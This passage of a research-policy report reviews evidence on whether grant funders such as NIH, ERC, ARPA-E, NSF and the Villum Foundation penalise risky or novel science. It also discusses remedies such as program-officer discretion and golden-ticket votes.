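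Switzerland's Sinergia program, which funds collaborative, interdisciplinary research with the potential for breakthroughs, produced a similar result. *Does It Pay to Do Novel Science?* (Ayoubi, Pezzoni and Visentin, 2021) used data on all applications to the program. Scientists with records of novel research were more likely to apply than their colleagues, but reviewers gave them lower ratings on average and they were less likely to win funding.

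Other programs show weaker effects, or effects on something other than novelty. Veugelers and colleagues describe a French study by Carayol and Lanoë of programs meant to open up new areas of research. Novel researchers applied more often there too, but were no more likely to get funding, which is disappointing given the programs' purpose but isn't a penalty. Veugelers and colleagues also cite a study by Bromham, Dinnage and Hua of more than 18,000 Australian proposals, which found that more interdisciplinary proposals were less likely to be funded. Those researchers could measure the proposals themselves, including rejected ones, but interdisciplinary work may be neither risky nor new.

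### Why novelty helps in some studies and hurts in others

NIH renewed novel grants more often, whereas reviewers at Harvard, the ERC and Sinergia marked novelty down. One likely reason is that renewal reviewers can see that the new idea has already produced papers, while the Harvard reviewers had only a plan. The studies also looked at different degrees of novelty. Azoulay and Greenblatt counted keyword pairs that other laboratories might have been using for up to three years, the Harvard study counted only pairs that nobody had published, and the ERC study looked at the most novel 1 percent of papers. Reviewers may like moderate novelty and distrust extreme novelty, as the Harvard scores suggest. But this can't fully explain the different results, because Azoulay and Greenblatt found much the same when they counted only pairs less than about a year old.

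Mikko Packalen and Jay Bhattacharya offer another clue in *NIH Funding and the Pursuit of Edge Science* (2020). They estimated the age of the ideas in published biomedical papers and checked which papers had NIH support. Papers built on fairly new ideas had NIH support more often than papers built on old ones. But papers that used very recent ideas had it less often than those whose ideas had had at least seven years to mature, and NIH's support for the newest ideas declined over time.

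This finding and the one on renewals could both be true, although they seem to contradict each other. Azoulay and Greenblatt compared researchers who had all already passed an NIH review, while Packalen and Bhattacharya compared papers with and without NIH funding. NIH may be slow to fund new ideas but willing to keep funding them once they have produced results. Published papers can't show whether reviewers caused the delay, though. Researchers working on the newest ideas may not have applied, or may not yet have had enough preliminary results to write a proposal.

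### Whether the penalty is too large

Some penalty for risk may be justified, so Azoulay and Greenblatt tried to test whether NIH's is larger than society should want.

Azoulay and Greenblatt first examined cases in which reviewers know least about a project's potential value. In a well-studied field, reviewers may have good grounds for thinking that a risky project isn't worthwhile. In a new field, even a failure can teach other researchers a lot, so a funder should tolerate more risk there. Yet the penalty for pivoting was about 58 percent steeper among grants of above-average novelty than among the rest, and the penalty for standing out was also larger. Novelty made little or no consistent difference to the penalties for citation spread and disruption. New investigators faced a larger penalty than established ones on most measures. Members of the National Academy of Sciences seemed to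 face a smaller one, but there were too few of them for a precise estimate.

The sharper penalty for new investigators doesn't show that NIH is making a mistake. Reviewers learn little from a disappointing grant about a scientist with thirty years of good results, but quite a lot about one with three. Reviewers who were only trying to judge ability would therefore react more strongly to a newcomer's failures. The sharper penalty for novel fields is harder to justify this way, but the evidence for it is also less consistent. In the newer abstract of their paper, Azoulay and Greenblatt state that the penalty is sharper for new investigators, but only that it "tends to be sharper" for more novel research.

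Azoulay and Greenblatt also borrowed a test from the economist Gary Becker's work on discrimination. If a bank demands stronger applications from one group of borrowers, those in the group who get loans should repay more reliably than other borrowers. Likewise, if NIH demands more of risky grants, the risky ones it renews should turn out better than the safe ones. They judged this by how often patents cited the grants' papers. Among renewed grants, patents cited papers from the most disruptive group more than twice as often as those from the middle group. The advantage was 36 percent for grants with the most pivoting and 46 percent for those with the widest citation spread. After adjustment for the researcher's publications, the advantages for disruption and pivoting remained, but the one for citation spread disappeared.

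This is the best available evidence that NIH is too cautious, but it has several weaknesses. The risk scores and the patent counts come from the same papers, so one outstanding paper can make a grant look both riskier and more useful. Patents also mostly reflect commercial uses, and may not reflect the value of basic research for decades.

A more basic problem is that the test compares averages, while a funder deciding whether to accept more risk needs to know how the next proposal in line would do. Suppose NIH renews ten risky grants and ten safe ones. Patents cite one risky grant 100 times and the others never, and they cite each safe grant eight times. The risky grants have the higher average, at ten citations per grant. But if reviewers were good at spotting the one likely success, the risky proposals they rejected may have had almost no chance, and funding more of them would be wasteful.

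A funder can also reasonably be cautious in its main program if it takes enough risks elsewhere. NIH has special awards for high-risk research, but it made only 106 in 2021, or 1.4 percent of the number of its R01-equivalent awards. That is too few to offset much caution in the main program. To learn whether the caution is excessive, NIH would have to fund some risky proposals that its reviewers would normally reject and follow them long enough to see what they produce.

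## Why applicants and panels choose safer projects

*Risky Business* (Musser, 2026) quotes the biologist Carl Bergstrom as saying that researchers blame agencies for not funding risky work, while agencies blame researchers for not proposing it. Both may be right, because applicants drop some risky ideas before any reviewer sees them, and reviewers mark down some of the rest.

### What applicants leave out

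*The Drawbacks of Project Funding for Epistemic Innovation* compared research funded by five large European and Dutch project grants with research funded by three Spinoza Prizes, a Dutch award that doesn't require a project proposal. The grant proposals contained risky elements, but only ones that could fail without endangering the rest of the project. In interviews, researchers explained this as a response to highly selective peer review. Eight cases are too few to show how common the practice is.

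Some applicants may propose work they have already finished and spend the grant on newer ideas. Interviewees in *Rethinking success, integrity, and culture in research (part 2)* had heard of researchers doing this. Their accounts are hearsay, but if the practice is common, proposals make science look more cautious than it is.

In *When Excellence Stops Producing Knowledge*, Müller (2026) draws on almost four decades as an applicant and panel member to argue that successful proposals become templates. Applicants learn to stress feasibility, show preliminary results and promise specific outcomes. Automation may speed this up, a concern that *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) raises about AI research. Caution may also pass from supervisors to doctoral students. Franzoni and Veugelers cite a study by Shibayama, Mattsson and Broström, which found that students pick up their supervisors'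 attitude to risk and keep it for at least ten years after training.

### Review before and after the research

Gross and Bergstrom (2021), in *Why ex post peer review encourages high-risk research*, offer an explanation that doesn't require anyone to dislike risk. They assume that a result is valuable if it changes what scientists believe, so the expected value of an experiment is

sum over all outcomes of (probability of the outcome × value of the change in beliefs)

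The answer depends on whose probabilities and beliefs go into the formula. Researchers who want to publish use their own probabilities but care about changing their colleagues' beliefs. Grant reviewers use their own probabilities because nobody knows the project's result yet.

Gross and Bergstrom imagine an experiment that would settle whether there is life on Mars. Seventy percent of scientists are almost certain that there isn't, and 30 percent are almost certain that there is. The result is worth 1 to each scientist who turns out to be wrong and 0 to each who was right. A believer in Martian life expects the experiment to change 70 percent of minds and so values it at 0.7, while a skeptic values it at 0.3. Reviewers value it at 0 if they consider only what they would learn themselves, since each expects to be right. If they consider what the whole community would learn, their average valuation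 is 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7, or 0.42.

The same reasoning explains why a researcher with an unusual belief may struggle to get a grant. Suppose a biologist is certain of a hypothesis, everyone else gives it a 20 percent chance, and one experiment would settle the matter. In their numerical examples, Gross and Bergstrom measure the error in a belief by its squared distance from the truth, so proof of the hypothesis would be worth (1 − 0.2)², or 0.64, to each colleague. The biologist is sure of getting that result and values the experiment at 0.64. Reviewers see an 80 percent chance that the experiment will disprove the hypothesis, which would be worth 0.2², or 0.04, so they value it at 0.2 × 0.64 + 0.8 × 0.04, or 0.16. An experiment on a hypothesis that everyone gives a 50 percent chance would be worth 0.25 to all of them. The reviewers would therefore rather fund that second experiment, even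 though the biologist would rather publish the first.

The reviewers may well be right. If 20 percent is a good estimate, the second experiment is the better choice. They make a mistake only if the biologist knows something that a proposal can't convey, so Gross and Bergstrom don't claim that reviewing proposals is bad for science overall.

Funders could encourage applicants to address disputed questions by asking reviewers to consider what their colleagues would learn from a proposal. In simulations, applicants proposed experiments to resolve disputes when reviewers did this, but avoided questions that divided the field when reviewers judged proposals by what they themselves expected to learn. Funders often don't tell reviewers which of these to consider. Panel meetings could help, because they reveal where scientists disagree.

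All this is theory. The model compares questions of equal importance and leaves out competition for a limited number of grants.

### Why rewarding effort discourages risk

A failed project can look much the same whether the researcher took a big risk or did little work. Gross and Bergstrom (2024), in *Rationalizing risk aversion in science*, base a second model on this problem. In the model, researchers choose how hard to work (e) and how much risk to take (r), each between 0 and 1, and their colleagues see only the results.

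In the main numerical example, the chance of a publishable result is e(1 − r), and the average value of such a result is r. Riskier projects therefore fail more often but are worth more when they succeed. Expected output is

e × r × (1 − r)

This is highest, at 0.25, when researchers work as hard as they can and set r at one half. If colleagues could observe effort, they could pay everyone who worked hard the same amount, whatever the result, and nobody would have a reason to avoid risk. But they can't, and paying everyone equally would leave researchers with no reason to work, so rewards have to depend on results.

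If every publishable result earned the same reward, researchers would set r at 0, which makes publication most likely but the results worthless. If rewards were proportional to a result's value, they would choose an r of one third. Output is highest at one half, but researchers stop short of that because they dislike uncertain incomes (the model represents their satisfaction by the square root of the reward). One way to get them to one half is to make rewards rise with the square of a result's value, so that a discovery twice as valuable earns four times as much. Half of all researchers would then get nothing, and average satisfaction, after a deduction for effort, would be 0.15, compared with 0.24 under proportional rewards.

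Scientists largely set these rewards themselves, through hiring, promotion and prestige. In the model, they choose a scheme that protects them better from bad luck, and output falls to about 0.203, 19 percent below the maximum. Funders face the same difficulty when they ask for bold proposals but judge applicants by the output of their last grant. Gross and Bergstrom think this mixed message may be a reasonable compromise for a community that can verify only results.

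Their proof that researchers take too little risk covers only the case where effort affects the chance of publication but not the value of what gets published. For the more realistic case, they give a numerical example. They also assume that all scientists are alike and that each attempts a single project, whereas real researchers can combine safe projects with risky ones.

If the model is right, researchers with more secure livelihoods should take more risks. In a study of 13,000 US faculty members described by Musser, Dashun Wang and colleagues found that researchers took more risks after getting tenure. But tenure also comes with age and experience, so security may not be the only cause. Long awards that tolerate early failure also rely on security to encourage risk-taking. The model also suggests that a funder able to check how hard researchers work could forgive failure without rewarding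 idleness.

Risk-taking could decline even if nobody responded to incentives. In the simulations in *The Natural Selection of Conservative Science* (2019), laboratories doing risky work were less likely to earn credit, so cautious methods could spread by selection among them. Larger rewards for risky successes made risk-taking more likely to spread.

### Scores that mix value with probability

Suppose a panel must choose between two proposals that cost the same. One has a 10 percent chance of producing something worth 100, so its expected value is 10. The other has a 90 percent chance of producing something worth 8, for an expected value of 7.2. A funder that wants the most value on average should choose the first.

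Franzoni and Stephan object to ordinary scoring because a single impact score combines value with probability. A reviewer who thinks a breakthrough is possible but unlikely will give a low score, which looks just like the score for a dull project that is sure to work. Many funders also score feasibility or methods, which can reverse the order of the two proposals. In the table, where 0 is the worst score and 10 the best, the risky project scores 10 for value and 1 for feasibility, and the safe one scores 0.8 and 9.

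| Scoring method | Risky project | Safe project |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expected value | 10 | 7.2 |
| Average of value and feasibility | 5.5 | 4.9 |
| Average with feasibility counted twice | 4.0 | 6.3 |
| Average after reviewers have already marked down value for the chance of failure | 1.0 | 4.9 |

The risky project still wins if both criteria count equally. It loses if feasibility has twice the weight, or if reviewers count the chance of failure under both criteria.

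Some evidence suggests that reviewers use weights like these. Franzoni and Veugelers cite an analysis of reviewers' scores in which criteria for a proposal's approach and methods counted about twice as much as those for its potential impact. This is a statistical association, and reviewers may rely on methods partly because they can judge them more confidently. An interviewee in *Peer reviewers' dilemmas* described a "terrifically exciting project" but worried that the applicant would be swamped with data, and admitted that they had perhaps been "a bit harsh".

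The experiment in *Peer review*, with 605 reviewers, gives more direct support. When the mock comments mentioned a risk, reviewers' scores for innovation and significance had less influence on their overall scores. A personality measure of reviewers' risk tolerance did not predict their overall scores. However, the comments described the risks in more detail than the benefits, which may explain part of the result. Fewer than 8 percent of the people invited completed the survey.

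As a remedy, Franzoni and Stephan propose asking reviewers to estimate a project's value and its probability of success separately. A panel could then tell a possible breakthrough from a dull project, but the estimates would have to be quite accurate. In the example, the risky project is better only if its chance of success is above 7.2 percent, so reviewers would need to distinguish a 10 percent chance from a 7 percent one. The funder would struggle to check whether they could, because even 100 independent projects with a 10 percent chance each could easily produce anywhere from 7 to 13 successes.

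Expertise is another constraint. Franzoni, Guerini and Stanaj (2024), in *Expert predictions and errors in research funding decisions*, found that evaluators' ability to predict a project's results depended on whether they had specific knowledge of its subject. A very new subject may have few such experts. If panels scored the value of success separately, applicants might also start to exaggerate it. Müller argues that more detailed criteria generally encourage more sophisticated attempts to satisfy them.

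### How reviewers respond to criticism

Reviewers often see one another's scores before they settle on their own. *Conservatism Gets Funded?* (Lane, Teplitskiy and colleagues, 2021) tested how this affects them in two grant competitions at a US medical school, with 369 evaluators and 97 proposals. After scoring a proposal, most evaluators saw invented scores attributed to other reviewers and could then change their own.

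Evaluators who saw scores lower than their own reduced theirs by 0.76 points on average, compared with those who saw similar scores. Those who saw higher scores raised theirs by only 0.45. Lane and colleagues conclude that criticism influences reviewers more than praise does. In the second competition, evaluators who saw lower scores were more likely to explain their decision by discussing the proposal itself, often its weaknesses.

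But evaluators who had given very high scores could only see lower ones, and those who had given very low scores could only see higher ones. The fairest comparison is among evaluators with middling scores, who could see either. They lowered their scores by 0.63 points when they saw lower ones and raised them by 0.56 when they saw higher ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Adjusting for the original score widens the gap to 0.66 against 0.50. The experiments are strong evidence that evaluators move towards one another's scores, and weaker evidence that they respond more to criticism.

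Lane and colleagues didn't measure how risky the proposals were. The bias would harm risky projects only if they have more visible weaknesses than safer ones, which is plausible but unproven.

### Averages and agreement

A panel's rule for combining reviews may count against a risky project even if individual reviewers are willing to support it. Averaging scores, for example, can hurt a proposal that divides reviewers. In a survey experiment by Carson and colleagues, biomedical researchers preferred to fund projects on which reviewers disagreed. The preference was strongest among those who knew the subject best, and it was weaker but still present when budgets were tight. The choices were hypothetical, but they suggest that averaging makes funding decisions more cautious than scientists would like.

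Panel discussion may add to the problem, because members who must decide together can most easily agree on uncontroversial proposals. Franzoni and Veugelers describe a study of ten years of proposals to the Novo Nordisk Foundation, a private Danish funder, by Feliciani, Christensen, Walsh and Franzoni. Individual reviewers gave novel and conventional proposals similar scores. After the panels met, however, novel proposals were 1.5 to 2 percentage points less likely to get funding than conventional ones with the same average score and budget in the same call. The average funding rate was 21.4 percent. This suggests that the penalty arises partly at the panel stage, but it doesn't show that the need for agreement caused it, since the panels may have noticed flaws that the individual reviewers missed.

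Funders can also reward agreement directly. The US National Science Foundation ran a pilot in which applicants reviewed one another's proposals and could earn a bonus for the quality of their reviews, judged by agreement with the other reviewers. *Incentives, Quality, and Risks* (2013) argues that the bonus discouraged reviewers from backing a risky proposal if they expected the others to disagree. A golden ticket, which lets one reviewer get a proposal funded over the others' objections, encourages reviewers to back risky proposals.

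### Choosing a portfolio

Franzoni and Stephan suggest that panels try to guard against an "empty basket", a project that produces nothing. That fear makes more sense for one project than for a whole program. Suppose a funder can make twenty grants and choose freely among independent projects like the two in the earlier example.

| Projects chosen | Expected total value | Chance of at least one breakthrough |
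| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 safe | 144 | 0% |
| 10 safe, 10 risky | 172 | 65% |
| 20 risky | 200 | 88% |

A program of twenty risky projects has a 12 percent chance of producing nothing. An even mix of safe and risky projects reduces that chance to nearly zero and still gives the funder a good chance of a breakthrough. A panel that judges proposals one by one may reject every risky project, even if all its members would have preferred the mix.

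The simplest remedy is to reserve part of the budget for risky proposals, so that they compete only with one another. Reviewers then have to recognize which proposals are risky, but don't need to estimate small probabilities precisely. They must still follow the instructions, and the European Research Council's experience shows that a mandate for bold research doesn't guarantee that they will. Funders would also have to reject some proposals that are better than ones they fund, which applicants may reasonably consider unfair.

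A more ambitious approach would be to choose projects that are unlikely to fail for the same reason, though a new line of research has no track record to judge this by. Franzoni and Veugelers think the approach suits programs with a definite goal, such as those of DARPA, the US defense research agency, which funds competing routes to the same goal. DARPA also pays in stages, as projects meet milestones. This limits the cost of failure if a small, quick test can show whether an idea works. It helps much less in the many fields where researchers need expensive equipment and a lot of work before they have any results.

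## Grants decided by one reviewer or program officer

A funder that thinks its panels are too cautious can let one person overrule them. That person may be a program officer on the funder's staff, as at the US energy research agency ARPA-E, or a reviewer with a "golden ticket" to fund a proposal the panel would reject. A proposal then needs only one supporter, but that person's mistakes and friendships also have more influence on what gets funded.

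### Program officers at ARPA-E

Congress created ARPA-E in 2007 to apply the methods of the defense agency DARPA to energy. Its program officers, called program directors, are technical experts on three-year terms. Each designs a program around a technical target. A 2010 program on batteries for electric cars, for example, aimed for a cost of $250 per kilowatt-hour or less, when a typical battery system cost $800 to $1,200.

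*Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds* (Goldstein and Kearney, 2024) describes how the agency then chooses what to fund. Applicants submit short concept papers, and the agency encourages some of them to write full proposals. Outside experts score these from 1 to 5, with 5 the best, for impact, technical merit, the team's qualifications and its management plan. Applicants can reply to the reviews. The program officer then recommends which proposals to fund, and the agency's head nearly always agrees. Officers can ignore the scores, but the agency keeps them, so Goldstein and Kearney could work out which proposals it would have funded by following the scores.

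They analyzed 1,216 full proposals from 2009 to 2015, of which the agency selected 31 percent. They also analyzed 165 projects that had finished by the end of 2015. To find projects that officers had picked over higher-scoring proposals, they compared each winner's rank by average score with the number of proposals its program funded. If a program funded nine proposals, any winner that ranked tenth or lower counted as "promoted".

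Of the finished projects, 55 percent were promoted. The share would have been zero if officers had strictly followed the ranking, and about 69 percent if they had picked at random. So officers gave the scores some weight, but their choices were closer to a random draw than to the ranking.

They particularly liked proposals that at least one reviewer scored highly, and a low score from another reviewer barely hurt a proposal's chances. If one proposal scored 4, 3.5 and 3 and another scored 5, 3.5 and 2, both would average 3.5, but Goldstein and Kearney's estimates imply that the second was about 14 percentage points more likely to be selected. The preference for a high top score held up when the researchers dropped proposals with fewer than three reviews. The general preference for proposals that reviewers disagreed about is less certain, because it lost statistical significance in that test.

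Officers also favored proposals that reviewers called "creative" over others with the same average score. This finding deserves less weight because Goldstein and Kearney tested fifteen words, and only 2 percent of reviews used "creative".

In interviews, several officers said they ignored the scores and read the comments instead. Some gave less weight to reviewers writing outside their field. Officers also tried to fund several approaches to the same goal, so the battery program funded new anode materials, new manufacturing processes and batteries without lithium. Outside reviewers could hardly have built such a portfolio, since half of them saw six proposals or fewer.

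The promoted projects did about as well as the others in the short term. Of all finished projects, 45 percent had produced a publication, 42 percent a patent application and 32 percent some commercial progress, such as private investment or a new company. Promotion by average score made no significant difference to any of these, but with only 165 projects, the study could have missed a large difference. Promoted projects were an estimated 3 percentage points more likely to lead to a patent application, with a margin of error of about 23 points. Projects with an especially hostile reviewer were 14 points less likely to lead to one, though one such result among fifteen comparisons could easily be chance.

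Equal performance may mean that officers spotted good projects that reviewers underrated. It may also mean that neither group could predict these outcomes, in which case a lottery might have done just as well. To find out, Goldstein and Kearney would have needed to know how the high-scoring proposals that officers rejected would have turned out if funded. The study also ended within six years of the first grants, while new energy technologies can take decades to spread. Kearney discloses working as an investor at a firm that supports some ARPA-E-funded companies.

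### Discretion that officers rarely used

ARPA-E's officers often chose not to follow the review scores. Officers at the National Science Foundation (NSF) could also fund some projects on their own judgment, but rarely did.

From 1990 to 2006, NSF's Small Grants for Exploratory Research let any program officer fund a short project without outside review. The limit was $200,000 per grant for most of that time. Researchers usually talked to the officer first, then sent a proposal of a few pages. *Evaluating transformative research programmes* (Wagner and Alexander, 2013) counts 4,972 grants worth $284 million, an average of about $57,000. In 2005, 76 percent of applications succeeded, more than three times the rate for ordinary proposals, partly because officers had already discouraged weak ideas in conversation.

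NSF allowed program officers to spend up to 5 percent of its funds on grants that they approved on their own. A 2001 review found that they were using about 0.6 percent of the agency's operating budget. Wagner and Alexander, who evaluated the program under contract to NSF, linked more than 10 percent of the grants to transformative results. They concluded that the program was highly successful and that officers should have used it more.

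The 10 percent figure is much less reliable than the 0.6 percent. Wagner and Alexander identified candidates from grantees' survey answers and program officers' comments. Analysts then looked for supporting evidence in citations and documents, favoring grants from before 2002. They set no explicit threshold for "transformative", and the article doesn't show the count behind the percentage. At one point it describes these successes as "creating whole new fields of scientific inquiry", but 10 percent of 4,972 grants would mean about 500 new fields, which is hard to believe.

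Some individual cases are impressive. In the early 1990s, a researcher used one of these grants to explore whether DNA could be read by passing it through a tiny pore in a membrane, which nobody had yet proposed in a refereed journal. The resulting paper became highly cited, and other groups took up the method. Another grant helped a biologist study how genes influence honeybee behavior, at a time when the biologist thought the usual genomics programs would not consider bees.

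Such cases show that officers could find good ideas, but not that they found them more often than panels did. Wagner and Alexander had no comparison group, so they compared the program with the National Academies' suggestion that about 3 percent of projects might be transformative. Because the program exceeded that figure, they argued that officers had still been too cautious. A generous definition of success would explain the result equally well.

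Eighty percent of more than 4,000 grantees answered the survey, which gives better evidence on who used the program. A quarter of respondents said an "extremely important" reason for applying was that a review panel would find their idea too risky, new, controversial or contrary to accepted views. Most of the others may have had different motives. Among grantees known to have submitted a regular proposal based on their results, 73 percent had won an award by the time of the survey.

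NSF later replaced the program with two others, EAGER for early-stage ideas and RAPID for urgent work, but officers still used them sparingly. David's *A Decade of Small, Fast Grants at the NSF* reports that the two together took less than 3 percent of NSF's budget even in 2020, when the pandemic had increased urgent grants. The Good Science Project, which argues for more use of such grants, cites a 2014 report in *Science* that many officers seemed uncomfortable funding research without outside reviewers. An officer who bypasses a review panel can't share the blame with it if the project fails.

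ARPA-E's short terms may encourage risk-taking, because program officers who will leave in three years have less reason to build a record of safe grants. Its leaders also expect officers to take risks. A funder that gives officers discretion without encouraging them to take risks may see little change in what it funds.

### Golden tickets and the Villum Experiment

Golden tickets let each panel member save one proposal that the others would reject, while the panel keeps its usual procedure for most grants. The case for them is strongest if discussion works against unusual ideas, as it seemed to at the Novo Nordisk Foundation, where novel proposals fell behind only after the panels met.

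The best-known example is the Villum Experiment, run by the Villum Foundation, a private Danish funder. It offers up to 2 million kroner (about €270,000) over two years for unusual ideas in technical and natural science. Applicants submit anonymous proposals to a panel of 21 scientists with no connection to Danish research. Three panelists independently rate each proposal for originality, potential impact and suitability for the program. A high mark for suitability means the idea is unlikely to fit a conventional program.

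Each reviewer may also cast one "decisive vote", which requires a written comment (Villum Foundation, 2022). The foundation ranks the proposals by score but tries to fund every one that has a decisive vote. Its staff and advisers check the CVs of the highest-ranked applicants only at the end. About 50 proposals reach the board with a recommendation, and most of them must qualify by score, since there can be at most 21 decisive votes.

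Even fewer votes will change a decision. In *Wildcard in the review panel*, Feliciani (2026) points out that reviewers who choose before they know their colleagues' opinions, as Villum's do, may use the ticket on a proposal that would have won anyway. Reviewers who choose after a discussion can see which proposals would otherwise lose, but they may not want to back a proposal their colleagues have just criticized. Feliciani suggests that funders check whether reviewers use their tickets, and whether they use them on proposals that would otherwise have lost.

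Measuring the scientific benefit is much harder. If half of Villum's tickets changed a decision, that would be about ten grants a year. Detecting a rise in the breakthrough rate from 1% to 2% would take about 2,300 grants in each group, as calculated earlier, so the foundation would need about 230 years.

Existing evaluations of the Villum Experiment address easier questions. In *Fun and less fun funding* (Kjær and Høg, 2023), 24 recipients described their grants as freer and less intrusive than mainstream ones. *Experiential affordances of research grant conditions*, from Aarhus University, reports that interviewees felt the program encouraged creativity, and concludes that it generally achieved its aim of promoting risky, novel work. However, the Villum Foundation funded the wider project that included this study. The researchers also interviewed only winners, and winners of an ordinary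 grant might have praised their funder too.

*Gender Disparity in Funding Rates in Double-Blind Grant Peer Review* (Madsen, Mongeon and Schneider, 2025) examined 2,041 applications from 2017 to 2021. Women had slightly lower success rates than men, mainly in the life sciences, even though reviewers didn't know who had applied. The gap disappeared once the researchers accounted for field and experience. The study is useful evidence about anonymous review but provides little evidence about golden tickets, because Madsen and colleagues describe funding as depending only on ranked scores.

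None of these studies separates the effect of the decisive vote from the effects of the program's other unusual features. Researchers may have felt free to take risks mainly because the review was anonymous or because the foundation asked for strange ideas.

### Does a lone supporter know something?

A golden ticket works best when a lone supporter has noticed something the other reviewers missed, because averaging the scores would give that insight little weight. But the supporter may simply be generous or mistaken, and then averaging helps by cancelling out individual errors.

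*Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket* (Wang, 2026) tested this with 10,625 papers rejected by the International Conference on Learning Representations, a machine-learning conference that publishes its reviewers' scores. The papers were submitted from 2017 to 2024, excluding 2020. Wang asked which of them a conference with room for 10 percent more papers should have accepted, and judged the choices by later citations.

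To imitate a golden ticket, Wang measured the gap between each paper's highest and second-highest scores. A paper scored 8, 4 and 3 has the same average as one scored 5, 5 and 5, but its gap is 4 instead of 0. Wang adjusted the gap for the paper's average score and number of reviewers, and said the papers with the largest adjusted gaps had the most "minority support". The table compares this rule and three others with a lottery among all the rejected papers.

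| Rule for choosing extra papers | Difference from a lottery, in citation percentile points | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Highest average score | +6.6 | 4.1 to 8.7 |
| Highest single score | +5.6 | 3.6 to 8.5 |
| Most disagreement | +1.9 | −0.3 to 4.3 |
| Most minority support | −1.1 | −3.6 to 1.0 |

Taking the papers with the next-best averages therefore beat minority support by 7.75 points. Much of this gap comes from how Wang set up the comparison, so it is weaker evidence against golden tickets than it looks. The adjustment removed the link between minority support and the average score, so choosing papers by minority support could not benefit from the information in that average. About 6.6 of the 7.75 points are the advantage of average scores over a lottery. Real reviewers would probably save their tickets for proposals that others also thought reasonably good.

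The comparison with the lottery is more informative, and suggests that one reviewer's unusual enthusiasm adds little to the average score as a predictor of citations. Wang also compared 698 pairs of papers matched on average score, year and number of reviewers. Papers with at least one score above the estimated acceptance threshold did only 0.2 points better than those without one, a difference well within chance.

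Choosing by the highest single score, however, did almost as well as choosing by the average. This suggests that a funder could back proposals with champions without giving up much average impact, as long as it didn't specifically seek out those that everyone else disliked. It doesn't show that champions have special insight, because papers with one very high score often had good averages too.

Wang couldn't find a citation record for 30 percent of the rejected papers, though the pattern held under three different assumptions about those papers. Wang also couldn't identify lenient reviewers, because the conference gives each reviewer a new anonymous name for each paper. A lenient reviewer's high scores therefore look like minority support in these data, whereas a real golden ticket system would give that reviewer only one ticket.

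### What conference papers cannot show about grants

Reviewers of a proposal have to guess the results that reviewers of a paper can read, so a lone expert's knowledge may matter more for grants. Researchers can submit a rejected paper elsewhere, so it still collects citations, but a rejected project may never happen. Wang's data therefore can't show what a funder would gain by paying for projects that would otherwise not happen. Papers also take up similar amounts of space in a conference, whereas one grant may cost ten times as much as another.

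Another problem is how Wang measures outcomes. The main results use citations over two years, which tends to favor conventional work, and average percentiles, which rare successes barely change. If one of a hundred papers chosen with golden tickets transformed its field and rose from the 50th percentile to the 100th, the group's average would rise by only half a point. Wang acknowledges that the result for averages doesn't settle whether golden tickets find more exceptional work.

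Wang describes data from the Swiss National Science Foundation in which 53 of 239 rejected proposals had at least one reviewer who voted above the funding line. A golden ticket, which lets one reviewer get a proposal funded, could have rescued any of those 53, although nobody knows how they would have turned out.

Funding the runners-up has a better record. When the 2009 US stimulus gave NIH's heart, lung and blood institute extra money, it funded 165 R01 grants that had missed its usual cutoff. Wang reports that their citation impact per million dollars did not clearly differ from that of 458 grants that had met the cutoff. This gives any funder with spare money an easy option to compare with golden tickets.

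In *Silicon Reviewers*, Renganathan, Mumtaz and Nagaraj propose testing golden tickets on AI agents trained to imitate expert panels. They have not yet reported results. They acknowledge that the method may miss how people behave in groups, which is a serious limitation because golden tickets are meant to protect one reviewer's choice from the rest of the panel.

### Favoritism, capture and political direction

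Defenders of peer review value its resistance to corruption and political influence, and letting one person decide gives up some of that protection. A program officer may favor friends or former colleagues. Even an honest officer may gradually adopt the interests of the researchers or companies they deal with, a problem known as capture. NSF's exploratory grants were vulnerable to both problems because most began with a private conversation, and researchers who already knew an officer probably found that conversation easier to start.

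Neither Goldstein and Kearney nor Wagner and Alexander tested whether officers favored people they knew. ARPA-E has some safeguards. A different officer takes over when the usual one has a conflict of interest, and short terms limit how long anyone controls a program. But an officer who will soon need another job may want to stay on good terms with possible employers.

Villum's rules offer more protection against favoritism. Reviewers don't see applicants' names, have no ties to Danish institutions, and must explain a decisive vote. Feliciani recommends that they explain both why the proposal deserves money and why they expect it to be rejected without a ticket. These precautions would be hard to copy in a small field, where reviewers can often guess who wrote a proposal.

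Political direction is a separate danger, as recent changes at NIH show. Its institute directors already had the final say over grants, but many used to follow funding lines, which the agency has now abandoned. The Congressional Research Service's *NIH Grants Policy Under the Second Trump Administration* (2026) links the change to an executive order of August 2025 and to new research priorities that NIH's director announced the same month. The priorities emphasize chronic illness, for example, and specify how NIH should invest in research on health disparities and transgender care.

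ARPA-E officers choose among technical routes to a published target, whereas an NIH institute director now weighs scientific merit against priorities that a political administration can change. The extra freedom could help a risky proposal with a mediocre score, but it could also let a director reject a good proposal on an unwelcome subject. Now that NIH has no funding line, exceptions are harder to spot, and outsiders will struggle to tell scientific judgment from political preference.

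Researchers also have to consider whether a grant will last. By April 10, 2026, NIH's parent department had terminated 1,392 NIH grants with $539 million still unspent, according to the Congressional Research Service. NIH ended fewer than six grants early between 2012 and January 2025, according to a Supreme Court dissent cited in the same report. NIH later reinstated many grants it had terminated or paused. Members of Congress have introduced bills to restrict terminations.

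NSF has also given its officers more discretion. Granted AI (2026), a company that serves grant applicants, reports that NSF has cut the minimum number of outside reviewers from three to two. From December 15, 2025, NSF also raised the limit for EAGER grants from $300,000 to $400,000 and for RAPID grants from $200,000 to $300,000. If reviewers' errors are independent, the average of two scores has about 22 percent more error than the average of three, so officers have good reason to rely less on the average score. But higher limits won't help much if officers remain reluctant to use these grants.

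NSF has discussed golden tickets since 2023, and Feliciani found no public report on their progress as of October 2025. Wang reports that NSF's budget request for fiscal year 2027 proposes trials across the agency but includes no plan to evaluate the outcomes. In September 2026 NSF announced an Office of Metascience, which could do that evaluation.

IFP, a US think tank, suggests that NIH test golden tickets by giving them to randomly chosen panels and tracking the novelty and impact of what they fund. NSF could learn more by letting every panel member name a proposal for a ticket, then funding a random half of the named proposals that would otherwise be rejected. It could spend the other half of the money on the proposals with the next-best average scores and compare the two groups, as Wang recommends.

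Breakthroughs are so rare that NSF would need many years to count enough of them, but it could find out much sooner whether golden tickets select riskier proposals. In *Evaluating a Grant Selection Process for NSF Inspire*, experts rated short summaries of projects without knowing which came from INSPIRE, an NSF program for high-risk research. They rated the INSPIRE projects as significantly riskier and more original than similar NSF grants, and 50 summaries were enough to detect the difference.

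## Funding people instead of projects: the Howard Hughes study

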